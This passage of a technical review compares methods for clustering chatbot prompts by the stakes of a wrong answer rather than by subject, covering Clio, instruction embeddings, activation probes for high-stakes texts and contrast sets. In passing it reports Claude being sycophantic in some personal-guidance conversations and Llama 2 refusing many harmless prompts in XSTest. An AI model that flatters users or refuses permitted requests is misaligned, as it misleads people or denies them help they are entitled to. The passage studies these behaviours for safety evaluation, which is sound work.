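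Sorting by embedding can also influence the groups. It would put the parent's question about paracetamol next to the pupil's, which could lead the model to write a topic about medicine. An analyst interested in stakes could instead sort the sample by descriptions of the possible harm.

On the Codex comments, accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 66.0% when Xu and colleagues added guidance to the prompt. Most of the guidance was background knowledge that helped the model understand the comments, such as the names of competing products and that a salad bowl stood on the presenters' table. The only instruction about the grouping was to put all comments about the presentation into one cluster. On CLINC150, an instruction to keep "yes", "no" and "unsure" apart raised accuracy from 87.1% to 87.3%. Both instructions concern how finely to divide the utterances, not which criterion to group them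 by.

None of the five collections has a second set of labels, so the results can't show whether ClusterFusion would switch from one property to another. Some Codex categories, such as "General Criticism" and "Future Use Case", describe a commenter's attitude or purpose. But they are mixed with subject categories, and no label in the five collections is independent of subject.

### Criteria as editable prompts

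A system from September 2026 for sorting customer support tickets relies even more on the prompt. It keeps a list of labels and processes tickets in batches of 15. For each ticket, it finds the five existing labels with the closest embeddings, and a language model either reuses one of them or writes a new one. The production prompt specifies categories that a support team could use to route tickets, such as "Refund for Damaged Item" instead of "Order Issues". In an evaluation on tickets from four brands, the system reused an existing label for about 90% of tickets. It took about 20 minutes per brand, compared with four minutes for the embedding-based pipeline it has replaced.

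The developers also tested the system on six public benchmarks, with a separate prompt for each. It averaged 59.3% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier method. The labels were the subjects of scientific papers, two sets of intents, the MASSIVE domains, types of named things such as companies, and relations between named things. None of these label sets was chosen to be independent of subject.

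Two of the six benchmarks are again the MASSIVE intents and domains. The prompt for intents instructs the model to separate setting, removing and asking about something within a domain, while the prompt for domains instructs it to ignore such differences. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, the ARI was about 0.54 for intents and 0.61 for domains, even though the system was not given the number of categories. A prompt alone can therefore control how fine the clusters are quite well. The domain prompt also included nine worked examples that named five of the 18 correct categories, which helped somewhat.

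An analyst could ask for stakes by rewriting such a prompt, but would also need to start with an empty list of labels, because the system never removes a label and prompts the model to prefer existing ones. If the list already contained "Refund for Damaged Item", the model might keep using it after the goal changed.

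## Clio and instruction embeddings: grouping real prompts by the task requested

Conversations with a chatbot can run to dozens of messages on several subjects, so an analyst who wants to cluster them has to decide what to compare. With Anthropic's *Clio*, the analyst states the goal as a question. A language model answers the question for every conversation, and Clio clusters the answers instead of the conversations. Clio's developers mostly asked what task the user wants the model to do, but an analyst could use the same system to ask what decision the user faces.

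### How Clio runs

In Clio, a facet is an attribute of a conversation. A program can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, but a language model has to write the ones that Clio clusters. For the main one, the model answers "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details. The researchers begin the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", so the model has to continue with a verb. The verb gives the task, and the rest usually names a topic.

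Clio then embeds the answers and uses k-means to group them into base clusters, sometimes many thousands. To protect privacy, it discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts. This filter could remove a rare kind of high-stakes decision, even if the answers had described it accurately.

For each remaining cluster, Claude reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 nearby answers from outside it, then writes a name and description that distinguish the two sets. To build a hierarchy, Clio embeds these names and descriptions and groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse.

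Clio names its base clusters after forming them, then uses those names for much of the higher-level grouping. The analyst can set a rule for the names, which Claude must also follow when proposing broader categories. A rule that names must state the consequences of a mistake couldn't separate prompts in the same base cluster, but it could bring together base clusters on different subjects.

In some examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the subject matters less as the categories get broader. One user asked about things that are epistemologically but not metaphysically real, and another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor when training a language model. The first prompt's base cluster concerns philosophy and the second's concerns language model development, but both belong to the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across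 diverse fields", which groups them by a very broad task.

The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations using 2024 models would cost about 49 US dollars, including 45 for answering the facet question. Asking a new question therefore costs nearly as much as repeating the whole run.

### Validation on conversations with known groups

To test the whole procedure, the researchers generated conversations whose correct groups they already knew. They wrote 20 categories, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude divided these into subcategories, wrote prompts for each in 15 languages, and continued the prompts into conversations. Clio summarised and clustered the resulting 19,476 conversations, then assigned each base cluster to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

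Accuracy was 84% on another 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 kinds of harmful or unethical request. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected the summaries and the quality of the test conversations.

These results are good evidence that Clio tracks subjects. But Clio received the correct categories for the final step, and none of them described how high the stakes were. When it created its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, though it put many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

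The researchers also checked the individual steps by hand. They judged 96% of the summaries of 200 real conversations accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some requests, so a single high-stakes question in a long, casual conversation could be lost. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

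For one facet, Claude rates how "concerning or potentially harmful" a conversation is from 1 to 5. On the same 200 conversations, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of these conversations, so many of the differences were probably easy to see. The scale's upper levels are for explicit threats, illegal activity and possible self-harm, so it doesn't measure stakes. The parent's question about paracetamol would probably get a 1, the score for a completely benign conversation.

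Clio uses these ratings to colour a map of clusters formed from another facet, but doesn't cluster the ratings themselves. An analyst could also colour the map by a rating of stakes, which would show where the high-stakes prompts are without regrouping them.

### Instruction embeddings: the task without the topic

Clio's answers mix the task with the subject. In *Instruction Embedding*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the task, which they define as a category of work that a user expects a language model to perform, usually expressed by a verb and a noun. For example, "write an article" is the same task whatever the article is about.

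Grouping prompts by task can go badly wrong with ordinary embeddings. "Tell me the main idea of this article" and "Tell me the gender of the author of this blog post" are different tasks, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Requests for a rhyming poem and a limerick, which are similar tasks, had a similarity of only 0.32. With instruction embeddings, the similarity was −0.03 for the first pair and 0.83 for the second.

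The instruction-embedding benchmark has 47,161 instructions in 1,353 task categories. Most come from three existing collections, and GPT-4 wrote some harder ones. For most instructions, a program analysed the grammar and used the main verb and its object as the category. The researchers then merged synonyms. One researcher checked 100 instructions and found 93 in the right category. The clustering test uses 3,291 instructions in 145 categories.

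The prompt method needs no training. It places the instruction in a template that presents the task as the essence of an instruction and ends with "the task of the given instruction is:". The embedding comes from the hidden states at the last token, so it represents the answer the model is about to give, as in PonTE. For comparison, Li and colleagues used a second template that asks only what the sentence means. They ran k-means with 145 clusters and obtained these adjusted Rand indices, without any fine-tuning for the benchmark:

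| Model | No template | Template about meaning | Template about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Vicuna is a model trained to follow instructions. Without a template, it tends to carry out the instruction, so its hidden states contain little information about what kind of task it was given. Changing the template to ask about the task instead of the meaning raised Vicuna's score from 0.19 to 0.53. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored worse with either template than with none, probably because it can't follow them.

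Li and colleagues also tried six templates about the task with Llama 2, with scores from 0.25 to 0.48. The two best templates end just where the model would have to name the task, while the two worst end with the user's instruction. So the position of the question may matter as well as its wording.

Fine-tuning on labelled instructions from 608 other categories raised Llama 2 to 0.91 with the task template and 0.75 without it. The training included difficult negatives, which were instructions that shared a verb or a noun but belonged to different categories. A model can evidently learn a general notion of "same task" and apply it to tasks it hasn't seen. The same training might work for grouping prompts by stakes, given enough labels.

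The categories follow grammar closely, however, which is a problem for questions because the benchmark groups most factual ones by their question word. Both paracetamol prompts begin with "What", so they would share a category with "What is the difference between machine learning and deep learning?" The other three high-stakes prompts in the opening table end with a yes-or-no question, and none of the low-stakes prompts does. Sorting all eight prompts by question form gives a V-measure of 0.52 against stakes, but only because of how the prompts happen to be worded.

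### A question about the topic or about the decision

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, used a facet question to study whether the ranking of models on LMArena depends on the kind of prompt. LMArena is a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two models' responses. For each prompt in a set of 135,634 votes, GPT-5 mini wrote a label of 12 to 20 words that had to include both the domain and the task or intent. Its instructions included "Ignore sentiment, style, or difficulty."

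The researchers embedded the labels, formed 400 clusters with k-means, and had GPT-5.2 arrange these into broader categories, which they corrected by hand. This produced 53 middle-level categories in eight groups. The middle level includes "Health & Wellness", "Food & Cooking", "Travel & Local" and "Finance & Investment", which closely match the four rows of the opening table. The method would therefore probably group the eight prompts by subject, even though the researchers chose it to capture intent.

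They repeated the procedure with 100 to 600 clusters to see whether the same prompts fell into the categories where model rankings diverged most. Agreement was 86%, which supports their conclusions about the leaderboard but doesn't test whether the labels captured what users intended.

The two tax prompts from the opening table show what a different question could do. The answers below are invented:

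| What the model must write | "How does capital gains tax on a house work? We cover it in class tomorrow." | "I sold my house and my return is due tomorrow. Do I owe capital gains tax?" |
|---|---|---|
| The domain and task | Tax law explanation of how capital gains tax applies when a homeowner sells a house | Tax advice on whether a homeowner owes capital gains tax after selling a house |
| The decision and the cost of a mistake | There is nothing to decide, and a mistake would mean confusion in class | The user must decide what to put on a tax return, and a mistake could mean a penalty |
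| The same, without naming the subject | The user is only learning, and a mistake would cost little | The user must act by tomorrow, and a mistake could be expensive |

The two answers in the first row share so many words that an embedding would probably place them close together. A label limited to the domain and task can include little about the stakes, whether or not the model is told to ignore difficulty.

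The second row separates the prompts, but "tax return" could still bring the homeowner's prompt closer to other questions about tax. In the third row, the answer would also suit the traveller whose passport is about to expire. As with the mushrooms and the carrots, the model has to judge how serious a mistake would be before it leaves out the subject. Clio's instructions already make the model leave out names and other proper nouns, so forbidding the subject would be a small change.

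A vague answer such as "a mistake could be expensive" would group the tax return with the passport, but it might also bring in someone choosing a sofa. The analyst could ask how large the loss would be and whether the user could reverse it.

### Studies that ask about seriousness

In a pilot that Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes, three outside groups each wrote their own questions for roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group's study, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, included a facet called task criticality that comes close to stakes. Claude considers how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how serious an error would be. It then chooses a level:

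| Level | Share of rated conversations | Example given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | Drafting personal notes |
| Operational | 24% | A draft presentation for a team |
| Consequential | 44% | A client email that needs careful wording |
| High stakes | 12% | A contract with legal liability |

About a third of all conversations received no level, because Claude judged that they didn't involve a task with clear stakes.

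The researchers validated each facet on only ten WildChat conversations, comparing their own labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's. Accuracy was initially 56%, and they rewrote the prompts until it reached 100% on the sampled conversations. This doesn't show how accurate the prompts would be on new conversations. Ten conversations also provide an average of only two examples for each of the five possible answers.

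A second check used 10,000 WildChat conversations to measure how evenly Claude's answers were spread across the possible labels. The entropy for task criticality was 0.75 of its maximum, so Claude was not giving nearly every conversation the same label. However, labels assigned at random would have scored higher, close to 1.

The definition favours work that produces something. The prompt lists "pure Q&A with no deliverable" as an example of a conversation without clear stakes, and the parent's question about paracetamol and the pupil's question could both easily fit that description. By contrast, the researchers rate a graded school speech about the Rohingya crisis as consequential in one of their examples. Conversations about personal health and lifestyle averaged 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.14 for legal and financial guidance. That ordering may be reasonable for a study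 of work, but a safety team looking for medical risks would need a different definition.

High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns and ephemeral ones 6.5, so clusters based only on conversation length would still partly match these labels.

Shao and colleagues used a second facet to cluster the high-stakes tasks separately. Claude first screened the conversations for high stakes, and 7.8% passed. It then described the high-stakes task in each, and Clio sorted the descriptions into 61 clusters in 11 groups. The names had to describe the type of task without mentioning the domain. Subject matter can't outweigh stakes here, because the low-stakes conversations were removed before clustering. The high-stakes clusters may still follow subject matter, and any high-stakes conversation the screen misses is left out.

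### Studies that ask about the user's decision

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also filters conversations before grouping them. A classifier selected about 38,000 of roughly 639,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It left out requests for objective information, which should exclude the pupil with the school report. The parent's question might pass, since the researchers mention medication doses among the high-stakes cases.

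They then sorted the selected conversations by subject into nine domains, such as health, career and relationships, so the decision at hand affected which conversations they studied but not how they grouped them. They report that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or praise the user, in 9% of these conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. They don't break these rates down by stakes, so the results don't show whether Claude was more or less sycophantic when a mistake would have been serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations. The researchers checked a small subset by hand and warn that the model may have misclassified some.

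Other studies from 2026 separate what a conversation is about from what the user wants, though each captures only part of the decision. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) defines intent as a task that doesn't depend on the topic, and sorts intents by how much of a decision the user hands to the AI. At the first level, Inform, the AI provides information. At the second, Shape, it helps with a judgement or choice, and at the third, Act, it carries something out. The pupil's question belongs at the first level. The parent's arguably belongs at the second, but so does a question about which film to watch, because the levels don't measure how serious a decision is.

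*Safety Nudges* (2026) uses a list of 24 purposes adapted from Chatterji and colleagues. The broad groups include "Seeking Information" and "Practical Guidance", which might also separate the pupil from the parent. GPT-5 mini assigns each conversation one dominant purpose, using only the user's messages. Leaving out the AI's replies also makes sense for judging stakes, because a reply full of warnings could make a harmless question look dangerous. But choosing only the dominant purpose could hide a brief, serious question.

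*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, uses a severity rubric that lists medical treatment, child safety and legal jeopardy as high-stakes domains, conflicts with friends as medium-stakes and entertainment choices as low-stakes. A model that relied on this list might rate both paracetamol prompts as high-stakes, since both concern medicine for a child. But the rubric also instructs the model to use its own judgement about possible harm, and it counts a financial decision as major above 10,000 dollars or 20% of the person's assets. A threshold like this can separate two prompts on the same subject if the user mentions the amount.

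### Why a task can still hide the stakes

"Asks for medical advice" is closer to a decision than "medicine" is, because it implies that someone has a choice to make and may act on the answer. That is true of the parent but not of the pupil. The parent, the homeowner and the traveller all want to know what to do, so clustering by task could group them together even though they ask about different subjects.

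The task requested is a poor guide to the consequences of a wrong answer. Asking whether to take a throat sweet before a concert and asking whether to take a second dose of heart medication are both requests for medical advice. "Write an email" covers both a birthday invitation and a resignation. Finer categories help only if they happen to separate prompts by consequence. The instruction benchmark divides prompts by verb and noun, which can be the same in high-stakes and low-stakes prompts.

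The Stanford results give a rough idea of how much grouping by task hides differences in stakes. Their nine domains are the top level of a clustering by user request. Legal and financial guidance has the highest average criticality, but only about 24% of its conversations were high-stakes, compared with 12% overall. A safety team that gave this whole domain a second check would spend about three quarters of its effort on conversations that weren't high-stakes, and would miss every high-stakes conversation in the other eight domains. The 185 finer clusters may separate the levels better. The researchers hardly tested their criticality labels, so these figures are better evidence that task and stakes differ than of how much they differ.

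## A data set of high-stakes and low-stakes prompts

Shao and colleagues compared their criticality labels with human labels on only ten conversations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied stakes in much more detail. They built a dataset of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, checked some of the labels by hand, and tested how well a classifier can tell the two apart. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that what a language model says or does could have substantial real-world consequences, for example when a chatbot gives medical or investment advice.

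The definition includes both prompts where a mistake could do harm and requests for help with something harmful, such as money laundering, where the danger comes from a correct answer. A safety team looking for users who need a careful reply would want to separate those requests from the parent's question about paracetamol. The definition covers only dangers that the context indicates.

### Situations first, prompts second

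When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, it relied too heavily on particular words to convey the stakes. They therefore divided the work into three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a pair of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given topic, type of person and kind of impact, such as financial consequences.
2. For each situation, it writes something a person might say or ask, in a given tone, length, language and style. Its instructions are to make the two texts as similar as their situations allow.
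3. It rates the stakes of each text and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers discard texts with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also train a classifier on word counts and discard texts that contain the most revealing words.

The variation in the second step makes it harder to guess the stakes from irrelevant features. For instance, an angry tone doesn't imply high stakes, because one of the low-stakes texts is a furious plea to stop arguing about where to have dinner. Classifiers trained on texts in one tone, length, language or style worked about as well on the others.

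The dataset has about 8,000 texts on more than 40 topics, and 4,862 of them are in English. Only 2,895 are questions or prompts to a language model. The rest are in other styles, such as third-person statements.

### Pairs with a common topic but different subjects

In the paper's main example, the topic is the environment, the people are teachers and students, and the impact is permanent harm. The high-stakes prompt is about how a coastal community can gather evidence against a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea. The low-stakes prompt is about how a teacher can revive students' interest in a composting project.

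Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reuse the data and give another pair. One text is a question about which features a new park should have, and the other is a request for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail. Bajwa and Poesio describe such pairs as matched by situation, not by text.

The texts have both topic and stakes labels, so an analyst could score clusters against either. If high and low stakes are about equally common within each topic, clusters that follow the topics will score close to 0 for stakes. But clusters that follow narrower subjects could score well even if the embedding captured nothing about stakes, because chemical pollution and composting, for example, would fall into different clusters. A cleaner test needs pairs of texts with the same subject but different stakes.

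### Telltale words that remain

Some obvious clues also remained after the filtering, such as the sentence "Lives are at stake" in the prompt about the dam. McKenzie and colleagues report that their word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data. The words that best predicted high stakes included "safety", "crisis" and "emergency", while "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

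"Whiskers" has nothing to do with consequences. It presumably comes from harmless texts about cats, so it is an example of subject matter predicting stakes. The other words are a problem too, because an embedding could place texts about a "crisis" close together based on their shared vocabulary, and the resulting clusters would agree well with the stakes labels. The same embedding might fail on the parent's prompt, which contains none of these words.

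### How well a model can read stakes

McKenzie and colleagues measured their classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen high-stakes text a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. With n_H high-stakes texts, n_L low-stakes texts and s for the classifier's score,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_H n_L}\sum_{h}\sum_{l}\mathbf{1}\big[s(h)>s(l)\big]$$

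if no scores are tied. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The eight prompts in the opening table allow 16 comparisons between a high-stakes and a low-stakes prompt, so a classifier that got 15 of them right would have an AUROC of 0.94.

The main classifier is a probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. It learns one vector, θ_v, that scores how strongly each token suggests high stakes and another, θ_q, that determines how much weight the token gets. If a_t is the hidden state at token t, the estimated probability of high stakes is

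$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t\,\theta_v^{\top}a_t\Big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\theta_q^{\top}a_t}}{\sum_u e^{\theta_q^{\top}a_u}}$$

where σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained the probe on their own texts and tested it on six outside collections. GPT-4o labelled these too, after receiving an instruction that asked whether the situation was high-stakes but didn't define the term. The researchers again removed ambiguous and low-confidence cases, then selected equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. To check the labels, members of the team rated a small random sample from each collection, with two people rating each text:

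| Collection | Test texts | Two people agree | A person agrees with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 80% | 89% |
| Prompts designed to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 58% | 75% |
| Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 79% | 87% |
| Medical reports | 604 | 85% | 93% |
| Social media posts, many about mental health | 540 | 85% | 92% |
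| Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 78% | 84% |

On average, people agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, so GPT-4o's labels are reasonable for fairly clear cases. Agreement was 58%, barely better than chance, for prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, many of which require cultural background knowledge.

The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916 on the six outside collections and more than 0.99 on held-out texts from the original dataset. A classifier based on TF-IDF word weights did much worse on the outside collections, so the probe had learned more than which words suggest high stakes. Asking Llama-3.3-70B directly whether the stakes were high worked better than the probe, with a mean AUROC of 0.929 or 0.970 (the paper gives both figures).

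A language model can therefore recognise stakes quite well in texts that were easy for GPT-4o to label. This is weaker evidence that it can recognise what a person would consider high stakes, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation of stakes.

The results also depend on how researchers build the probe. Bajwa and Poesio trained several on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using part of the same data. Their best probe reached 0.996 on held-out texts from that dataset, but none exceeded 0.774 on the chatbot conversations. They suggest that the model's size explains the drop, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since McKenzie and colleagues' probe on the same model averaged 0.887 over the six collections.

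A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when high-stakes texts are rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the main probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were high-stakes, it would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99.

The probe was weak on the social media posts, where nearly all the language models it was compared with did better. McKenzie and colleagues don't know exactly why, but they noticed that it often gave high scores to very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?" Single words could also mislead it. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". A mild phrase such as "minor wound" sometimes made it underestimate a serious situation.

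### A stakes label does not make a cluster

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of labelled examples, whereas k-means uses no labels. An AUROC of 0.916 shows that a model's hidden states contain information about stakes, but clusters may not follow it, as with the countries in the news articles.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) similarly argues that probes trained without labels work only if the desired feature is the most salient one, whereas supervised probes need the feature only to be present.

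Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a prompt names a feature that isn't the most salient. They used Llama 3.1 8B to label political statements by either factual correctness or political leaning, without giving it correct labels for the task. Every method's labels matched political leaning when the prompt asked for it. But when the prompt asked for factual correctness, the labels still matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except those that combined many probes found by principal component analysis.

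The same pattern appeared with news comments. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The model had no training in following instructions, so a current chatbot would probably do better. The methods also assigned labels instead of forming clusters, and stakes was not one of the features tested. Still, naming a property in the prompt was often not enough to make the labels follow it when another property was more prominent.

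If an analyst only wants to separate high-stakes prompts from low-stakes ones, a classifier is enough and there is no need to cluster. To let stakes influence a larger set of clusters, the analyst could add the classifier's score s to each embedding x as one more number, multiplied by a weight c. The squared distance between two prompts would then be

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+c^2(s-s')^2$$

Increasing c has the same effect as stretching b in the opening toy example. It separates the levels of stakes, but prompts within each level may still divide by subject.

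*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) suggests a way to reduce the influence of subject without stakes labels. Its method first clusters a model's hidden states, which divides the texts by their most salient features. It then adjusts each cluster separately to have the same mean and spread, so that other differences stand out. In the toy example, subtracting each subject's mean would remove the two numbers that represent the subject and leave only b or −b. K-means with two clusters would then separate the prompts perfectly by stakes.

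Real prompts would still differ in length, tone and much else after this adjustment. If nearly all prompts on one subject had high stakes, subtracting their mean would also remove most of the information about stakes. The original method avoids a similar problem by clustering the average of two versions of each text, one for each possible answer, but ordinary prompts don't come in two versions. Canavan and colleagues tried this adjustment in some of their tests and concluded that it did not change their overall findings.

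### When the prompt leaves out the important facts

A prompt's stakes can depend on something the user didn't mention, so even a perfect reader of the text can misjudge them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of responses that are safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The question is ordinary, and the model suggests eating a little less and weighing yourself once or twice a week. But the user is a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, and this advice could trigger a relapse.

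To measure the effect of such facts, Kempermann and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a profile written by someone with professional experience in the field. The table gives the range of mean scores across the three models:

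| Questions | User unknown | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6 to 5.0 | 5.4 to 5.8 | 4.4 to 4.9 | 2.9 to 3.2 |
| Health | 5.0 to 5.1 | 5.1 to 5.4 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 2.8 to 3.0 |

The same answers scored about two points lower when the user was highly vulnerable. Part of this drop may come from the instructions, which allowed o3 to subtract a point for such users. The researchers also didn't check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. A drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

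Users can only partly solve the problem by mentioning relevant facts themselves. When the researchers added the five facts that professionals considered most relevant to each prompt, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users fell from about 2 points to between 0.7 and 1.4.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found a similar effect in real conversations. Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories. For each of 5,657 health conversations, the researchers compiled a profile of the user from earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then rated ChatGPT's responses with and without the profile. Adding the profile raised the share of high-risk conversations from 29.3% to 44.9%, with increases of 13.4 to 16.6 percentage points across the four countries. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed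 low-risk without the profile became high-risk.

Questions about fitness and lifestyle changed most, rising by 26 to 30 points. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for toning muscles. The rating fell from 6 to 1 once Gemini was told that the user had had surgery on the small intestine.

This study used the same rule about subtracting a point. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that the rule doesn't explain the result, because separate ratings of the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards in the response all shifted toward greater risk. Their argument is reasonable, but all the ratings come from one model that had just read the profile.

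The published shares imply that the ratings with and without the profile put about 21% of the conversations in different risk groups. If we treat the ratings with the profile as the correct labels, a clustering that perfectly reproduced the ratings without it would have a V-measure of only about 0.30. This illustrates the problem but doesn't set an upper limit for clustering by stakes, because both sets of ratings concern ChatGPT's responses and not the users' prompts. Still, a low score against well-informed labels could mean that the prompts lack the necessary facts, even if the clustering method works perfectly.

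This problem largely doesn't affect McKenzie and colleagues' results because they removed texts with middling or uncertain ratings, which may include many prompts whose stakes depend on who is asking. It still appeared in the conversations about software tools, where the probe missed cases that were high-stakes because of how a company used the model. For example, looking up a stock price is routine unless a trading firm is about to act on it.

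The profiles in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study raised ratings of how likely harm was by 0.55 to 0.73 points, but ratings of its severity by only 0.32 to 0.39. They conclude that people can largely tell from the text alone how bad the harm would be, but that the user's circumstances determine whether it threatens that person. An analyst who has only the prompts should therefore get more reliable answers by asking how bad a mistake could be than by asking how likely harm is.

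The analyst could also let the model answer that the stakes depend on a missing fact, and have it name the fact. For the question about losing weight, it might write "serious if the user has had an eating disorder". Prompts with such answers could form their own group. A safety team may want to see this group because one follow-up question to the user could establish how high the stakes are.

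## Matched prompts on one subject: a test of whether clusters follow stakes

Suppose a safety team clusters 100 prompts, and one cluster contains all 50 about medicine while the other contains all 50 about cooking. Human raters judged 45 of the medical prompts to be high stakes, but only 5 of the cooking prompts. The clusters have a V-measure of 0.53 against these ratings, higher than any method reached for question intent on StackOverflow, but the whole score comes from subject matter.

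Half of the prompts have high stakes, so H(C), the uncertainty about a prompt's stakes, is 1 bit. Each cluster has 45 prompts at one level and 5 at the other, which gives

$$H(C|K) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$$

Homogeneity is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. Completeness is the same because the clusters are also equal in size, so V is 0.53.

To remove the effect of subject, the team can measure what the clusters reveal about stakes within each subject. The usual measure is the conditional mutual information. With S for the subject,

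$$I(C;K|S) = H(C|S) - H(C|K,S)$$

This is the uncertainty about a prompt's stakes that remains when we know its subject, minus the uncertainty that remains when we also know its cluster. In the example, both terms are 0.469 bits, so the difference is 0 and the cluster adds no information about stakes once the team knows that a prompt is about medicine.

Anyone with subject labels can compute this, but broad labels can still mislead. If the five low-stakes medical prompts were all about hay fever, clusters that separated hay fever from other illnesses would remove all the uncertainty about stakes within medicine, even though they grouped prompts by a narrower subject, not by stakes. A stricter test needs matched pairs, such as the pupil's and the parent's questions about paracetamol, where even the drug is the same.

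No published clustering test appears to hold the subject fixed and vary the stakes. The texts of McKenzie and colleagues come closest, but their pairs share only a broad topic, as with the chemical plant and the composting project. Researchers have built similar tests for other properties, and most of what a test for stakes would need already exists in some form.

### Writing the pairs

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small changes to examples from ten existing test collections, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one film review, for instance, they turned a complaint that the jokes fail to connect with the audience into praise. An original and its changed versions form a contrast set. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of strong models of the time on five of the collections:

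| Task | Original examples | Changed examples | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

People found the changed examples hardly more difficult, scoring 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the changed ones. The models had evidently relied on patterns that happened to work in the original collections, and the safety team's clusters rely on the same kind of pattern with medicine and cooking.

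Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write the changes by hand without looking at a model's output, because examples chosen for one model's mistakes would reflect its quirks. For most collections, each change took one to three minutes. At that rate, an analyst with 250 high-stakes prompts could write a low-stakes partner for each in 4 to 13 hours. The resulting 500 prompts could cover 50 narrow subjects, with five pairs on each.

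"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" also points out that a contrast set can show that a model gets a distinction wrong but can't confirm that it gets the distinction right in general. Matched pairs have the same limit. If both paracetamol prompts land in the same cluster, the clustering has failed to separate them by stakes, but success on 50 subjects wouldn't guarantee success on the next one.

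Similar wording matters as much as a common subject. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe contrasts made with minimal edits, such as a question about killing a person. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 that placed an alarming word in an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

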